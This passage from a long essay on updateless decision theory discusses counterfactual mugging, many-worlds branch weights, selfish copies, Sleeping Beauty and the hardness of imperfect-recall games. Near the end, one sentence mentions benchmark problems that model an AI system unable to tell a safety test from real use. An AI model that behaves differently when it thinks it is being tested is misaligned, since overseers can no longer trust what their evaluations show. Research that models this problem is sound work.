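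Dai then asked whether the commenter would start putting all their money into lottery tickets if they had a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai suggested, they already care more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point but still wanted to know what they would actually experience, since wishing had always failed in the past. The lottery test shows that people act as if they had sensible weights, but not that the weights are values, because someone who believes in a single real world wouldn't buy the tickets either.

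One commenter on Benya's post argued that choosing how much to care about each world can rescue any theory. Suppose the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere, and a man believes there is a teapot in orbit between Mars and Jupiter. Infinitely many copies of him live in solar systems with such a teapot. He can say that those copies matter most, and then he makes no error by acting on his belief. The commenter suspected that people who claim to value simplicity only wish they did, because it would make their theory work. Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between favoring simple worlds and favoring teapot worlds, but said that from his own point of view simple worlds really are more important, just as killing is bad.

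The commenter then imagined two groups of physicists with different simplicity weights, who disagree about what a large collider will find. After the experiment, the losing side could say that they turned out to live in a more complicated world than the ones they care most about, and that they had never made a prediction. The dispute would be ethical, and no experiment could settle it. This is a serious drawback, because we normally think that a physicist whose forecast fails has made a mistake.

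Under Matolcsi's method, a person who cares mainly about wonderful worlds but sees an ordinary one has little influence on the wonderful ones, and so has little reason to act differently. This argument does not cover weights that fit all past evidence but favour a pleasant future, such as placing half of all concern on worlds where tomorrow's lottery ticket wins. For those, he relies on the further judgement that narrower and stranger groups of worlds deserve less concern. He would give no separate weight to a difference as mundane as how a coin landed, so heads and tails worlds count equally and an updateless agent pays Omega. But an agent that has always cared a thousand times more about heads worlds will refuse, and on the fourth reading nobody can show that it has made an error.

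### If the other worlds do not exist

Most people doubt modal realism, but an agent can act on the argument without being sure of it. Let r be the agent's credence that the tails world exists. Paying costs $100 for certain and brings $10,000 to the tails world if there is one, so an impartial agent should pay when

r × 10,000 > 100

which means that r need only be above 1%. With smaller prizes the doubt matters more. In the bet that wins $2 or loses $1, where the predictor pays only people who would have paid after losing, the loser should pay only if r is above one half. UDT recommends paying in both cases. An agent that is unsure of modal realism therefore agrees with UDT when the prize is large compared with the cost, and may disagree when it is not.

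If r is zero, the agent needs a different reason to care. According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, someone might have intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds. Dai similarly suggests that we may value mathematical structures directly. Such an agent would pay because it wants things to have gone well if the coin had landed tails. But if the tails world does not exist, no hospital receives the $10,000, while the hospital here loses $100. The charge of parochialism is also weaker, since an agent that refuses to pay is not neglecting anyone real.

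Such preferences would also not extend to every case that UDT covers. Suppose that Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, asks for $100 because the digit is even, and says it would have paid if the digit had been odd. An agent that formed its prior without knowing the digit may have given odd and even equal weight, and an updateless agent that keeps this prior will pay. But there is no possible world where the digit is odd, and *Disentangling four motivations* calls it nonsensical to care intrinsically about impossible worlds. Tegmark's multiverse does not help, since no mathematical structure contains a different π. At most, there might be a world where Omega bet on the opposite parity and where what happens is linked to the agent's choice in this one.

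*Disentangling four motivations* also describes being updateless, in one sense, as having preferences about counterfactual worlds. A person who has these preferences already has a reason to pay the $100. Someone who lacks them and rejects modal realism can accept every step of the argument from such preferences to UDT and still keep the money.

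## Many-worlds quantum mechanics and the weights of branches

Under modal realism, an agent must choose its own weights for the other worlds. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may supply them, because the physics that implies other worlds also assigns a number to each. An agent could care about every world in proportion to its number. Whether it then has a reason to pay Omega depends on what the numbers are and on whether it still cares about worlds that have already split off from its own.

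### Branches and their weights

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its quantum state. An electron's state can combine several positions in a *superposition*, with a number called an amplitude for each. Anyone who measures the position finds just one. Under the Born rule, the chance of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude, so amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 give chances of 0.64 and 0.36.

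On the many-worlds view, which Hugh Everett published in 1957, all the results occur. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains why nobody notices. If a person looks at a cat in a superposition of alive and dead, the standard equation predicts a superposition of someone who sees a live cat and someone who sees a dead one, not someone who sees a blurred cat. The cat also affects the air and everything else around it, so the whole planet soon divides in the same way. The two parts stop interfering with each other, which physicists call decoherence. Wallace compares these parts, or *branches*, to Earth and Mars, which hardly affect each other.

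The square of a branch's amplitude is its *weight*. The weights of all the branches add up to one, and when a branch splits, the new branches share its weight. The number of branches is not well defined. According to Wallace, describing the same events in finer detail can raise the count from 100 branches to 10,000, and even the ratios between such counts are unstable.

Wallace argues that no rival theory reproduces more than a small part of quantum mechanics' predictions. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) reply that many-worlds cannot account for the Born rule, on which nearly all those predictions depend. If both results are certain to occur, it is unclear what a 64% chance of one of them could be.

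### Caring about successors

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposes an answer that doesn't rely on chance. A person who knows the quantum state before a measurement knows that they will have a successor who sees each result, so they have nothing to be uncertain about. They still have to balance their successors' interests. In one example, a person who hates olives can sign a form so that the successor who sees one result gets chocolate and the successor who sees the other is force-fed olives. If the olives are as bad as the chocolate is good, the person should sign when the chocolate branch has more weight.

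Greaves calls the weights a *caring measure*. A rational person cares about each successor in proportion to its weight, and uses these degrees of care in place of probabilities when calculating expected utility. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that what matters in survival is having future selves with the right mental and causal connections to one's present self. On that view, a person about to split has the same reason to care about every successor as other people have to care about their single future self. The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) gives a similar rule, under which people care about all their "successive worlds" in proportion to weight.

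Dai's weights of concern left the agent free to choose the numbers, whereas Greaves wants physics to supply them.

### What Deutsch and Wallace try to prove

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to prove that a rational agent who believes in branching must use the Born weights. Wallace later strengthened the argument. His unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), which he warns he may no longer endorse, illustrates the first step with a particle that decays in one branch but not in the other. Bet A pays $1,000 if the particle decays, and bet B pays the same if it doesn't. A device then erases every trace of the decay and of the agent's choice. Whichever bet the agent chose, one branch now contains an agent with the money and the other an agent without it.

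Wallace's example has no weights, but the reasoning also applies to two branches of equal weight. The bets then lead to the same physical future, so an agent that cares only about what happens after the erasure should be indifferent between the bets. It must therefore care equally about the two branches.

Now suppose that decay has a weight of ⅔ and no decay has ⅓. An experimenter can split the decay branch into two branches of ⅓ each by linking the particle to a second system. The agent should care equally about the three resulting branches, and decay occurs in two of them, so decay should get ⅔ of the agent's concern. Applying this answer to the original experiment requires what Wallace calls Measurement Neutrality, the assumption that the agent does not care how a measurement is made.

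An agent that wants to count each successor once will object, because the second system turns two successors into three. Greaves replies that no such count exists. But she does not find Measurement Neutrality compelling in itself, because a measurement is a physical process like any other, and different ways of measuring produce different branches. She recommends accepting the Born weights as something close to a basic principle of rationality, partly because nobody has found a sensible and systematic alternative.

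Opinion on the theorem remains divided. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, calls it "little short of a philosophical sensation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the papers that followed as mostly critical, and *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) treats the justification of the Born rule as an open problem for many-worlds.

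Adlam and Barandes think that no such justification can succeed. If a jar holds 43 red marbles and 57 others, the fraction of red marbles is 43%, but this becomes the probability of red only when someone draws a marble by a process that ignores colour. In many-worlds, nothing draws one branch from the many, so they think there is nothing to assign a probability to. Greaves can accept this, because she needs only a rule for action. But Adlam and Barandes also argue that any extra principle of rationality that yields the Born rule will either conflict with the physics of many-worlds or be unjustified.

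### Why concern might not follow the weights

Price (2008) asks in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* why a branch's weight should matter to a rational agent at all. In a single world, we give little thought to unlikely harms because they probably won't happen, but in many-worlds, a harm in a low-weight branch certainly happens to somebody.

Price imagines losing a leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to copy his whole body and give him the copy's leg, which will leave a legless twin in another ward. He feels uneasy about this, and learning that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight does not reassure him.

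Price compares choosing between quantum bets to dividing goods among a group of people, where a weighted sum is not the only reasonable standard. Many people would rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, even though no child gets less under the unequal will. These people have preferences about the whole distribution. In many-worlds, every branch is real, so an agent can likewise have preferences about the whole quantum state. Price concludes that rationality determines how an agent should act on those preferences, but not what they should be.

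Some of the principles he mentions would change what an agent does when Omega asks for money. An agent that refuses to harm one successor for another's benefit would not want its successor in the heads branch to pay, even if the branches had equal weight. An agent that accepts small losses for most of its successors so that one can win a fortune might want its successor in the heads branch to pay, even if the tails branch had almost no weight.

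Price's examples show that a reasonable person could depart from the weights, but not that the weights are a bad guide. The weights are still the only numbers in the physics for comparing branches, and an agent that wants to add up gains and losses across branches has no obvious alternative. Deutsch and Wallace's argument is persuasive for such an agent, but less so for one that does not want to add them up.

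### Counterfactual mugging with a quantum coin

Suppose Omega offers the same game, for $100 and $10,000, but replaces its coin with a quantum measurement whose two results have known weights. The money again belongs to a hospital, which exists in both branches.

| Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Value of paying by weight | Value of paying if each branch counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −50 + 5,000 = 4,950 | 4,950 |
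| 0.99 | 0.01 | −99 + 100 = 1 | 4,950 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | −99.5 + 50 = −49.5 | 4,950 |

An agent that values branches by weight should pay in the first two cases and refuse in the third. The right choice changes when the tails branch has a weight of 1/101, or just under 0.01. An agent that counts each branch once would pay in all three cases.

Counting branches fails because irrelevant events can change the count. If an unrelated measurement splits the heads branch into 200 branches, paying costs $100 in each, or $20,000 in total, and still brings in only $10,000. An agent that counts branches would then refuse to pay, although nothing that matters to the hospital has changed. Saunders notes a related inconsistency: if a further measurement splits only the heads branch in two, the share of branches with heads rises from one half to two thirds, but heads has not become more probable.

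Saunders proposes counting branches of equal weight instead. The case with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 then has 99 heads branches for every tails branch. Paying costs 99 × $100 = $9,900 and brings in $10,000, a gain of $100 over 100 branches, or $1 per branch, as in the table. This makes the weights look like a count of branches, but the agent must already have decided to treat branches of equal weight equally. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that Saunders's rule does not follow from the core postulates of quantum mechanics.

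The commenter on Taylor's post wanted all of reality to have equal weight. In many-worlds, this can mean that a given amount of weight counts the same in any branch, including the agent's own, but it cannot mean that every branch counts the same. An agent that is impartial in this sense will sometimes refuse to pay.

It will also refuse in Nesov's original problem, where the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches. If tails has a weight of one in a million, paying is worth about −$99.99. A UDT agent whose prior gives even odds to "nearly all heads" and "nearly all tails" still pays. It pays because of a possible quantum state that turned out not to be the real one, and no branch contains that state. The argument from many-worlds therefore supports UDT only when the coin really does split the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a claim that even ordinary coin tosses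 do this, but describes how often splitting happens outside laboratories as a complex question. Branching doesn't help when Omega uses a digit of π, which is the same in every branch.

### Branches that have already split off

The table adds up the gains and losses in both branches, as an agent would before the measurement. Greaves's rule supports that calculation then, because both branches will contain the agent's successors. But Omega asks for the money after the measurement. The agent that has seen heads will go on splitting, and all its successors will be in heads branches. The agent in the tails branch is more like a sibling. Greaves says that the two are not the same person, although each is a later stage of the person who made the measurement. If the agent that has seen heads cares only about its own successors, it will therefore count paying as a loss of $100 with no gain.

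In ordinary physics, it makes no difference whether an agent cares about its siblings. Let w_H and w_T be the weights of the two branches, and let a_H and a_T be what the agent does in each. Without a predictor, the total value across the branches is

w_H × U_H(a_H) + w_T × U_T(a_T)

The agent in the heads branch can change only the first term, so it does the same thing whether or not it cares about the second. Omega changes the total to

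w_H × U_H(a_H) + w_T × U_T(a_H)

The act after heads now appears in both terms, so an agent that cares about its siblings may act differently from one that doesn't. The branches are linked only because Omega, in the tails branch, has correctly predicted what the agent does in the heads branch. No signal passes between them. A CDT agent refuses, as it did under modal realism.

An agent that accepts the link needs a further premise to get from Greaves's rule to paying, namely that it still cares about a branch at full weight after splitting from it. This is plausible for an agent that wants to help patients wherever they are, because seeing heads tells it only which patients are nearby. The premise is easier to accept given Price's argument that a caring measure, if it works at all, should cover anything the agent values in future branches, not only the agent's own successors.

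The premise is less plausible for an agent that wants the money for itself. Greaves's case for the caring measure relied on a special connection between a person and their successors, which siblings lack. At a 2007 conference, she responded to the comparison with dividing goods among a group by pointing out that successors are all the agent, unlike the members of an ordinary group. This reply helps her defend using a weighted sum, but it gives the agent no reason to care about a sibling.

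Requiring consistency over time does not seem to remove the need for the premise. Greaves accepts a principle of Wallace's, under which an agent that has rationally chosen a strategy for later should keep to it unless it gains relevant information. If an agent planned to pay and then learns that it is in the heads branch, that information is relevant if it wants the money for itself, but not if it wants both hospitals to do well. The principle therefore leads to paying only if the agent already cares about the other branch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most recent versions of the Deutsch–Wallace proof also assume that an agent's preferences are consistent over time. But an agent that cares only about its successors can satisfy this assumption in every ordinary quantum experiment, where nothing it does affects a sibling, so it can accept the Born weights there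 and still refuse Omega.

How much the agent must care about its siblings in order to pay depends on the branch weights. When the weights are equal, it must care just over a hundredth as much about the other branch as about its own, as under modal realism. Suppose instead that its own branch has weight 0.99 and the other has weight 0.01. If the agent cares k times as much about each unit of weight in the other branch as in its own, it values paying at −99 + 100k. It therefore pays only if k is above 0.99, which requires almost perfect impartiality.

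The LessWrong post *SUDT* describes a case with much higher stakes. A coin with a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing heads has landed heads, and the agent must choose between giving humanity an excellent future and wiping it out. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have given humanity the excellent future if it predicted that the agent would choose extinction after heads, and otherwise would have wiped humanity out. If the coin is quantum, an agent that cares about branches in proportion to their weight should choose extinction in its own branch, because the tails branch has 999 times the weight. An agent that cares about its own branch a hundred times more than its weight warrants should still choose extinction there.

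## Whether utility should depend on where one is

In Lewis's multiverse and in Everett's, an agent that has seen heads can still keep its $100 if it cares only about its own world or branch. Such a preference is *indexical*, meaning that it depends on which person, time or world is the agent's own. The commenter on Taylor's post suggested that value should not depend on this. If so, an agent that learns where it is has no reason to change what it wants, and it cannot refuse Omega because the $10,000 would go to another world or branch.

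### Beliefs and preferences about location

In 1979 Lewis argued that some beliefs are about where one is in the world and not about what the world is like. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and a complete description of the world would not tell him. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as being the god on the tallest mountain. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) uses Lewis's term *centred world* for a possible world together with a centre, which may be a place, a time or an observer. In these terms, each god knows which world he is in but does not know which centre is his.

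Preferences can also be centred on a particular person or place. One of the gods may want there to be more manna in the world, or he may want to be the one who throws it. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They use the same words, but they want different things if they live in different countries.

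Knowing one's location is separate from caring about it. An agent that gives its winnings to a hospital may know which branch it is in and still care equally about the hospitals in both branches. A god who does not know whether he is the one with the manna may still want to be, and so care about his location.

### An offer to one of two copies

In Dai's design for UDT, the utility function assigns a number to complete histories of worlds. Suppose a machine is about to copy a person, and copy 1 will then be able to gain $100 by making copy 2 lose $300. If copy 1 accepts, the history records that copy 1 is $100 richer and copy 2 is $300 poorer, but it doesn't mark either of them as "me". A function of the history alone therefore gives the same number whichever copy does the calculation. "I want more money for myself" requires a function of centred worlds, which also specify who "I" am, so it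 can't be a UDT utility function.

Before the copying, a selfish person gives each copy an even chance of being the one she will become. She values the offer at

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −$100

and would forbid copy 1 to accept it. After the copying, she learns "I am copy 1" and values the same offer at +$100. She has learned nothing new about the world, since she knew all along that copy 1 would get the offer and would know that it was copy 1. Her valuation changed only because "me" now refers to one copy.

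A UDT agent can care about the two copies equally or give them any other weights, as long as the weights stay the same.

| Agent | Weights before copying (copy 1, copy 2) | Value of the offer | Weights once copy 1 knows who it is | Value of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 0.5, 0.5 | −$100 | 1, 0 | +$100 |
| UDT, equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | −$100 | 0.5, 0.5 | −$100 |
| UDT, unequal weights | 0.8, 0.2 | +$20 | 0.8, 0.2 | +$20 |

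The UDT agent accepts whenever copy 1 has more than three quarters of the weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, copy 2 also values the offer at +$20, even though it loses $300. Under ordinary selfishness, by contrast, each copy would give itself the larger weight.

Like an updating agent that foresees Omega's game, the selfish person conflicts with her later self. Before the copying, she would pay up to $100 for a lock that stops copy 1 from accepting, and copy 1 would then pay up to $100 to break it.

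### Three ways to build a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai (2011) considers how to make an agent selfish, in the hope of learning what human selfishness is. The first design gives the agent a utility function that depends on its own perceptions. An example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and tries to maximise the reward it receives. The second design has a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent, so it always favours whoever fits that description. In the third, the agent begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

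According to Dai, the first and third designs are not reflectively stable, and both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Some commenters doubted that AIXI could represent the game, since it models the world as a computable program but is not computable itself. Dai answered with a simpler version of AIXI that considers only two environments, one for each way the coin can land. After seeing heads, this version assigns zero probability to the tails environment and keeps its money. The second design is stable, but it cannot be how humans work, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

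One commenter replied that a brain needs only a way to point at itself, much as a file offset, a number that marks a position in a file, points to data. The offset refers to the right data as long as it stays on the same computer, even if someone moves the computer to another room. This explains how selfishness can arise without a description, but it doesn't make selfishness stable. If someone copies the whole computer and the two machines then store different data, the same offset refers to different data on each, and selfish copies come to disagree in the same way.

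Dai then asks what a person should do with unstable selfish values. An AI of the third design would freeze its current values, because freezing is the best option by those values. A human might instead decide that letting observations change those values was a mistake, and rewind them. In the copying example, copy 1 would accept the offer if it froze its values after learning who it was, and refuse if it rewound them to just before the copying. If it rewound them to before its first observation, it would no longer be selfish at all. UDT doesn't determine which to do, because an agent can follow UDT after either freezing or rewinding its values. Dai also leaves open the possibility of keeping the unstable way of deciding because one values being that kind of agent.

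### Whether the conflict between copies is a mistake

Dai has treated this as a serious gap in UDT. In a comment on *SUDT*, Dai wrote that "UDT is incompatible with selfishness", so it was hard to argue that UDT must be right about counterfactual mugging. Dai began a 2023 list of open problems with the same point. Humans seem to have indexical values, but these are not reflectively stable, and UDT avoids the problem only by using a kind of utility function that cannot contain them.

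Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, replied that humans may well have these values but that rational agents should resolve them. Kosoy compares selfishness between copies with *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern of impatience that makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Suppose a woman values a reward by dividing it by one plus the number of weeks until it arrives. She values $100 in ten weeks at 100/11 ≈ 9.1 and $150 in eleven weeks at 150/12 = 12.5, so she wants to wait for the $150. Ten weeks later, she values the $100 at 100 and the $150 at 75, so she would rather have the $100 now. The LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* also uses hyperbolic discounting to introduce the conflicts between an agent's preferences at different times that UDT should remove.

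Kosoy sees both as disagreements about values between versions of one agent, which exist at different times in one case and side by side in the other. Kosoy counts not caring about one's copies as a failure of rationality, because it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about them. A rational agent's versions would negotiate until they acted as a single agent with consistent values.

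The comparison is convincing for the person who has not yet been copied, since she would lose by leaving the choice to copy 1. It is less convincing for copy 1, because the impatient woman will herself go without the extra $50 next week, whereas copy 1 will never become copy 2. Copy 1 also has no reason to negotiate, because it already has the offer and copy 2 has nothing to give in return. Both would agree to refuse the offer if neither knew who would receive it. Like the argument from reflective stability, the comparison shows why an agent should commit itself before being copied, but it gives copy 1 no reason to refuse if no commitment was made.

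A commenter on *SUDT* offered a different argument against selfish copies. If an agent cares about certain things today, it will want both of its copies to care about those things tomorrow. It seems incoherent for it to want copy 1 to care only about copy 1 and copy 2 only about copy 2. Another commenter replied that a selfish agent might want its future versions to be free to pursue their own interests, as some parents want for their children. Dai added that an AI might keep its selfishness because it values being selfish, or because it has found a way to cooperate with agents whose preferences conflict with its own. These are possible reasons for an agent to accept a loss, but the two copies in the copying example still lose $200 between them.

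### What Sleeping Beauty should pay

Armstrong uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show how much an agent's decision depends on what its copies want for one another. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide the highest price x she would pay. Armstrong uses only the coin's odds, her preferences and the fact that identical copies will decide alike, and he assigns no probability to her being at a particular waking.

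Suppose first that she wants money for a single cause. If she buys at every waking, the cause loses x after heads and gains 2(1 − x) after tails, so on Sunday she expects it to gain

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

Beauty would want her later selves to buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit itself to a later decision if its later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. He also considers a version where no Beauty exists on Sunday and a machine creates one or two copies after the toss. Nobody can make a commitment in that version, so he adds the principle that a problem's history should not affect the choice if the agents, options, consequences and probabilities are the same.

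Selfish copies need a third principle, because they want different things. The two possible copies are Beauty and Snow White. After tails both exist, and after heads only one does, with each equally likely to be the one. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about Beauty, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty ignores Snow White if both exist, but counts Snow White as herself if only Snow White exists.

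| What Beauty cares about | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A single cause, or the total welfare of the copies | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x | 2/3 |
| The average welfare of the copies | ½(1 − x) − ½x | 1/2 |
| Herself, physically defined | ½(1 − x) − ¼x | 2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically defined | ½(1 − x) − ½x | 1/2 |

All the copies agree about the coin and differ only in what they care about, although their prices of two thirds and one half look like bets by people who hold SIA and SSA probabilities respectively. The price can also change gradually with whom Beauty cares about. If she wants to raise the average welfare of a population that includes n other people, her highest price is (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n). This is 0.50 when n is 0, 0.57 when n is 1 and 0.65 when n is 10, and it approaches two thirds as n grows.

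Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will want to do so. But the interests of selfish copies don't conflict in this problem, because neither knows which copy she is, so the best price for one is also the best price for the other. As Adlam points out, copies with identical experiences have to use the same strategy, and none can design one that benefits itself more than the rest. Their interests conflict only when they learn something that tells them apart, as copy 1 does.

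Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* extends this reasoning to agents that are not identical. It relies on a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on the agents' joint choices that comes true if they all believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because each would then expect to gain by defecting, and both would defect. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of worlds. Armstrong regards this as UDT applied to problems about location. He leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains, so the theory does not settle the dispute between selfish copies that know who they are.

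Adlam reaches a similar conclusion about probabilities but draws a different lesson about preferences. Suppose someone makes five copies of a sleeper, assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feeds them for a year in proportion to their numbers. Before it can weigh itself, each copy bets on its own number. If the copies care equally about all five, they should bet on 1, because two of them have that number. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should bet on 10, because the largest copy has 10/18 of the total mass and the two smallest have 2/18 between them. In each case, they bet as if the weights they give to the copies' interests were probabilities. Adlam argues that no experiment can show which weights are correct and that reason does not require any particular set, as long as none is negative.

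The claim that nobody is obliged to care about other copies supports UDT in allowing unequal weights for copies, but not in requiring those weights to stay fixed. If the claim is true, copy 1 is not obliged to care about copy 2 once it knows which copy it is.

### When copies affect what is good for each other

*Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai, 2009) gives a reason unrelated to fairness for assigning utility to whole worlds. The axiom of independence, one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory, requires an agent that prefers A to B also to prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. This is reasonable when A and C belong to different possible worlds, only one of which is real, but less reasonable when A happens to one copy of the agent and C to another, because then both happen.

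In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one that works. Since you will both press the same button, A and B each have a 50% chance of success, and C is certain to succeed.

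C is clearly the best button, but no calculation that values each location separately can explain why. Getting vaccine A is as good for you as getting vaccine B, and pressing C gives you an even chance of either. By the axiom, a mixture of two equally good things should be no better than either of them, so C should not be the best button. A calculation that compares whole outcomes ranks "one of us gets each vaccine" above "we both get A", and it doesn't use the probability of being the original.

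The example shows that preferences about the whole group need a utility function over whole worlds. Someone who cares only about their own immunity has an even chance of it whichever button they press, so they can satisfy the axiom and have no reason to prefer C. The example therefore doesn't count against indexical preferences. The vaccine game is a problem for someone who wants to use probabilities of location to pursue a shared goal, and UDT solves it by not using those probabilities.

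### Whether one utility function is simpler

The commenter on Taylor's post also counted simplicity in favour of UDT. If m₁ and m₂ are the amounts that the two copies receive in a world w, the UDT agent's utility function is

U(w) = k₁ × m₁(w) + k₂ × m₂(w)

with one pair of weights for all occasions. The selfish person uses weights of 0.5 and 0.5 before the copying, 1 and 0 if she finds that she is copy 1, and 0 and 1 if she finds that she is copy 2. UDT can represent any one of these pairs as a special case. For example, an agent that always gave all the weight to copy 1 would accept the offer. But it cannot represent all three pairs at once, since that would require the weights to depend on what the agent has observed.

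Weights on possible worlds work in the same way. A commenter on *SUDT* proposed four outcomes for that post's version of counterfactual mugging, depending on whether the future is good or bad and whether the decider lives to see it. A decider that is indifferent between good and bad futures in other worlds will choose what is best after heads and ignore the tails world. The author accepted this, because a decision theory takes an agent's values as given. The author also noted that, in counterfactual mugging, assigning the same utility to every outcome the decider doesn't experience has the same effect as updating. An agent with this utility function refuses to pay and still follows UDT.

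The author gave two reasons not to read updating this way. First, the author imagined being a version of the decider that is never conscious but whose choice still affects the real world, and did not think that such a version would stop caring about that world. Second, the constant utility assigned to worlds without the agent can affect its choice. Suppose that an agent's policy determines whether it will exist, with a value of 3 if it does. If the constant is 2, the agent should choose to exist, and if the constant is 4, it should not. Ordinary updating has no number that corresponds to this constant, so it stops resembling a special utility function when a choice affects who exists.

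Since UDT allows so many utility functions, its simplicity cannot by itself be a reason to pay Omega. The argument must be that fixed weights are simpler than shifting ones, which is doubtful. The selfish person's three pairs of weights all follow from one rule, "care about whoever is making this choice". Conditioning on evidence is also a single short rule that applies to every observation. A UDT agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has to store a number and some way of telling the copies apart, and with a hundred copies it may need 99 numbers. Fixed weights are easy to describe if they are equal, but complete selfishness is also easy to describe.

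The comparison also depends on the language, as it did for the simplicity of worlds. Selfishness is short to describe in a language with a word for "I", but a language that can only describe worlds from outside needs the detailed self-description of Dai's second design. Even if everyone agreed on a language, it is not clear why simpler preferences should be better. People favour simple hypotheses partly because they expect them to predict well, but a preference does not predict anything. One of Armstrong's examples of an agent without indexical preferences wants only to increase the number of paperclips, which is simpler than anything most people want.

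One advantage of fixed weights is that every copy ranks the available policies in the same order, so none would pay for a lock that another would pay to break. An agent therefore has a reason to want fixed weights before it is copied, whether or not they are simple.

### A simple standard that is hard to apply

The updateless standard is easy to state, but finding the policy that meets it can be very hard. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for agents that forget, including agents with several copies that cannot share information. In one example, the agent chooses L, C or R and later chooses X or Y. It earns 5 for choosing L, then R, then X, and 1 for choosing R immediately, then Y. Every other sequence earns nothing. When it chooses among L, C and R, it cannot remember whether it has already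 chosen L.

| Policy | Value from the start | Does CDT with SIA keep it? | Does EDT with SSA keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

An agent that follows the first policy cannot earn anything by departing from it once, since the agent needs both L and R to earn 5. EDT rejects that policy because EDT considers changing the response on both occasions. But EDT keeps the second policy, because improving on it would mean changing the responses to two different observations together. The agent has to compare combinations of responses to find the third policy.

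Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, even when there is only one observation and no run lasts more than three moves. A policy that passes the CDT test appears to be easier to find, because the agent can search for one by repeatedly making small improvements. In many standard problems, finding such a policy to high precision belongs to CLS, a class of problems that a computer can solve by making improvements until none remain. The search can still take a very long time, but no problem in CLS is NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

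The experiments in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* show how large the practical difference can be. They cover 61 problems, some of which model an AI system that cannot tell a safety test from real use. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees a nearly optimal answer if it finishes, finished on only 28% of them. A form of regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, reached a policy that passes the CDT test, to within a small tolerance, in 90% of the problems.

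On a small problem of about 3,000 nodes, or points in the decision tree, Gurobi took a minute and regret matching took about a quarter of a second, and both found a policy worth 6.25. On a random problem of about 42,000 nodes, regret matching typically settled on a policy worth 0.65, while Gurobi found one worth 0.69 before it ran out of time. The researchers also constructed a problem on which all their fast methods settle on a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

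Some kinds of forgetting are easier to handle. Fast methods exist for problems in which everything a player forgets follows from forgetting its own earlier actions. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) extends these methods to some other problems by changing the order of the actions.

In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert a problem with forgetting into an equivalent one without it. They assume that the player always knows how many moves have passed, which excludes the absent-minded driver. The new problem can be exponentially larger, so they also give a more compact way to represent the player's strategies. Its size is at most roughly that of the original problem multiplied by (b + 1)^(k + 1), where b is the largest number of actions at any point and k measures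 how much the player can forget. With two actions, the multiplier is 27 when k is 2 and 177,147 when k is 10. They show that, under a standard assumption about computation, no method can do much better in general.

These results are not a reason to judge policies from one's present location. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to tell whether any policy would give a CDT agent with SIA probabilities a given expected utility after a particular observation. An agent that looked for the best whole policy from its present location would therefore face the same difficulty as a UDT agent. Self-ratifying policies are easier to find because the agent can stop at the first one it reaches, even if it is poor.

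## Which prior the policy is judged by

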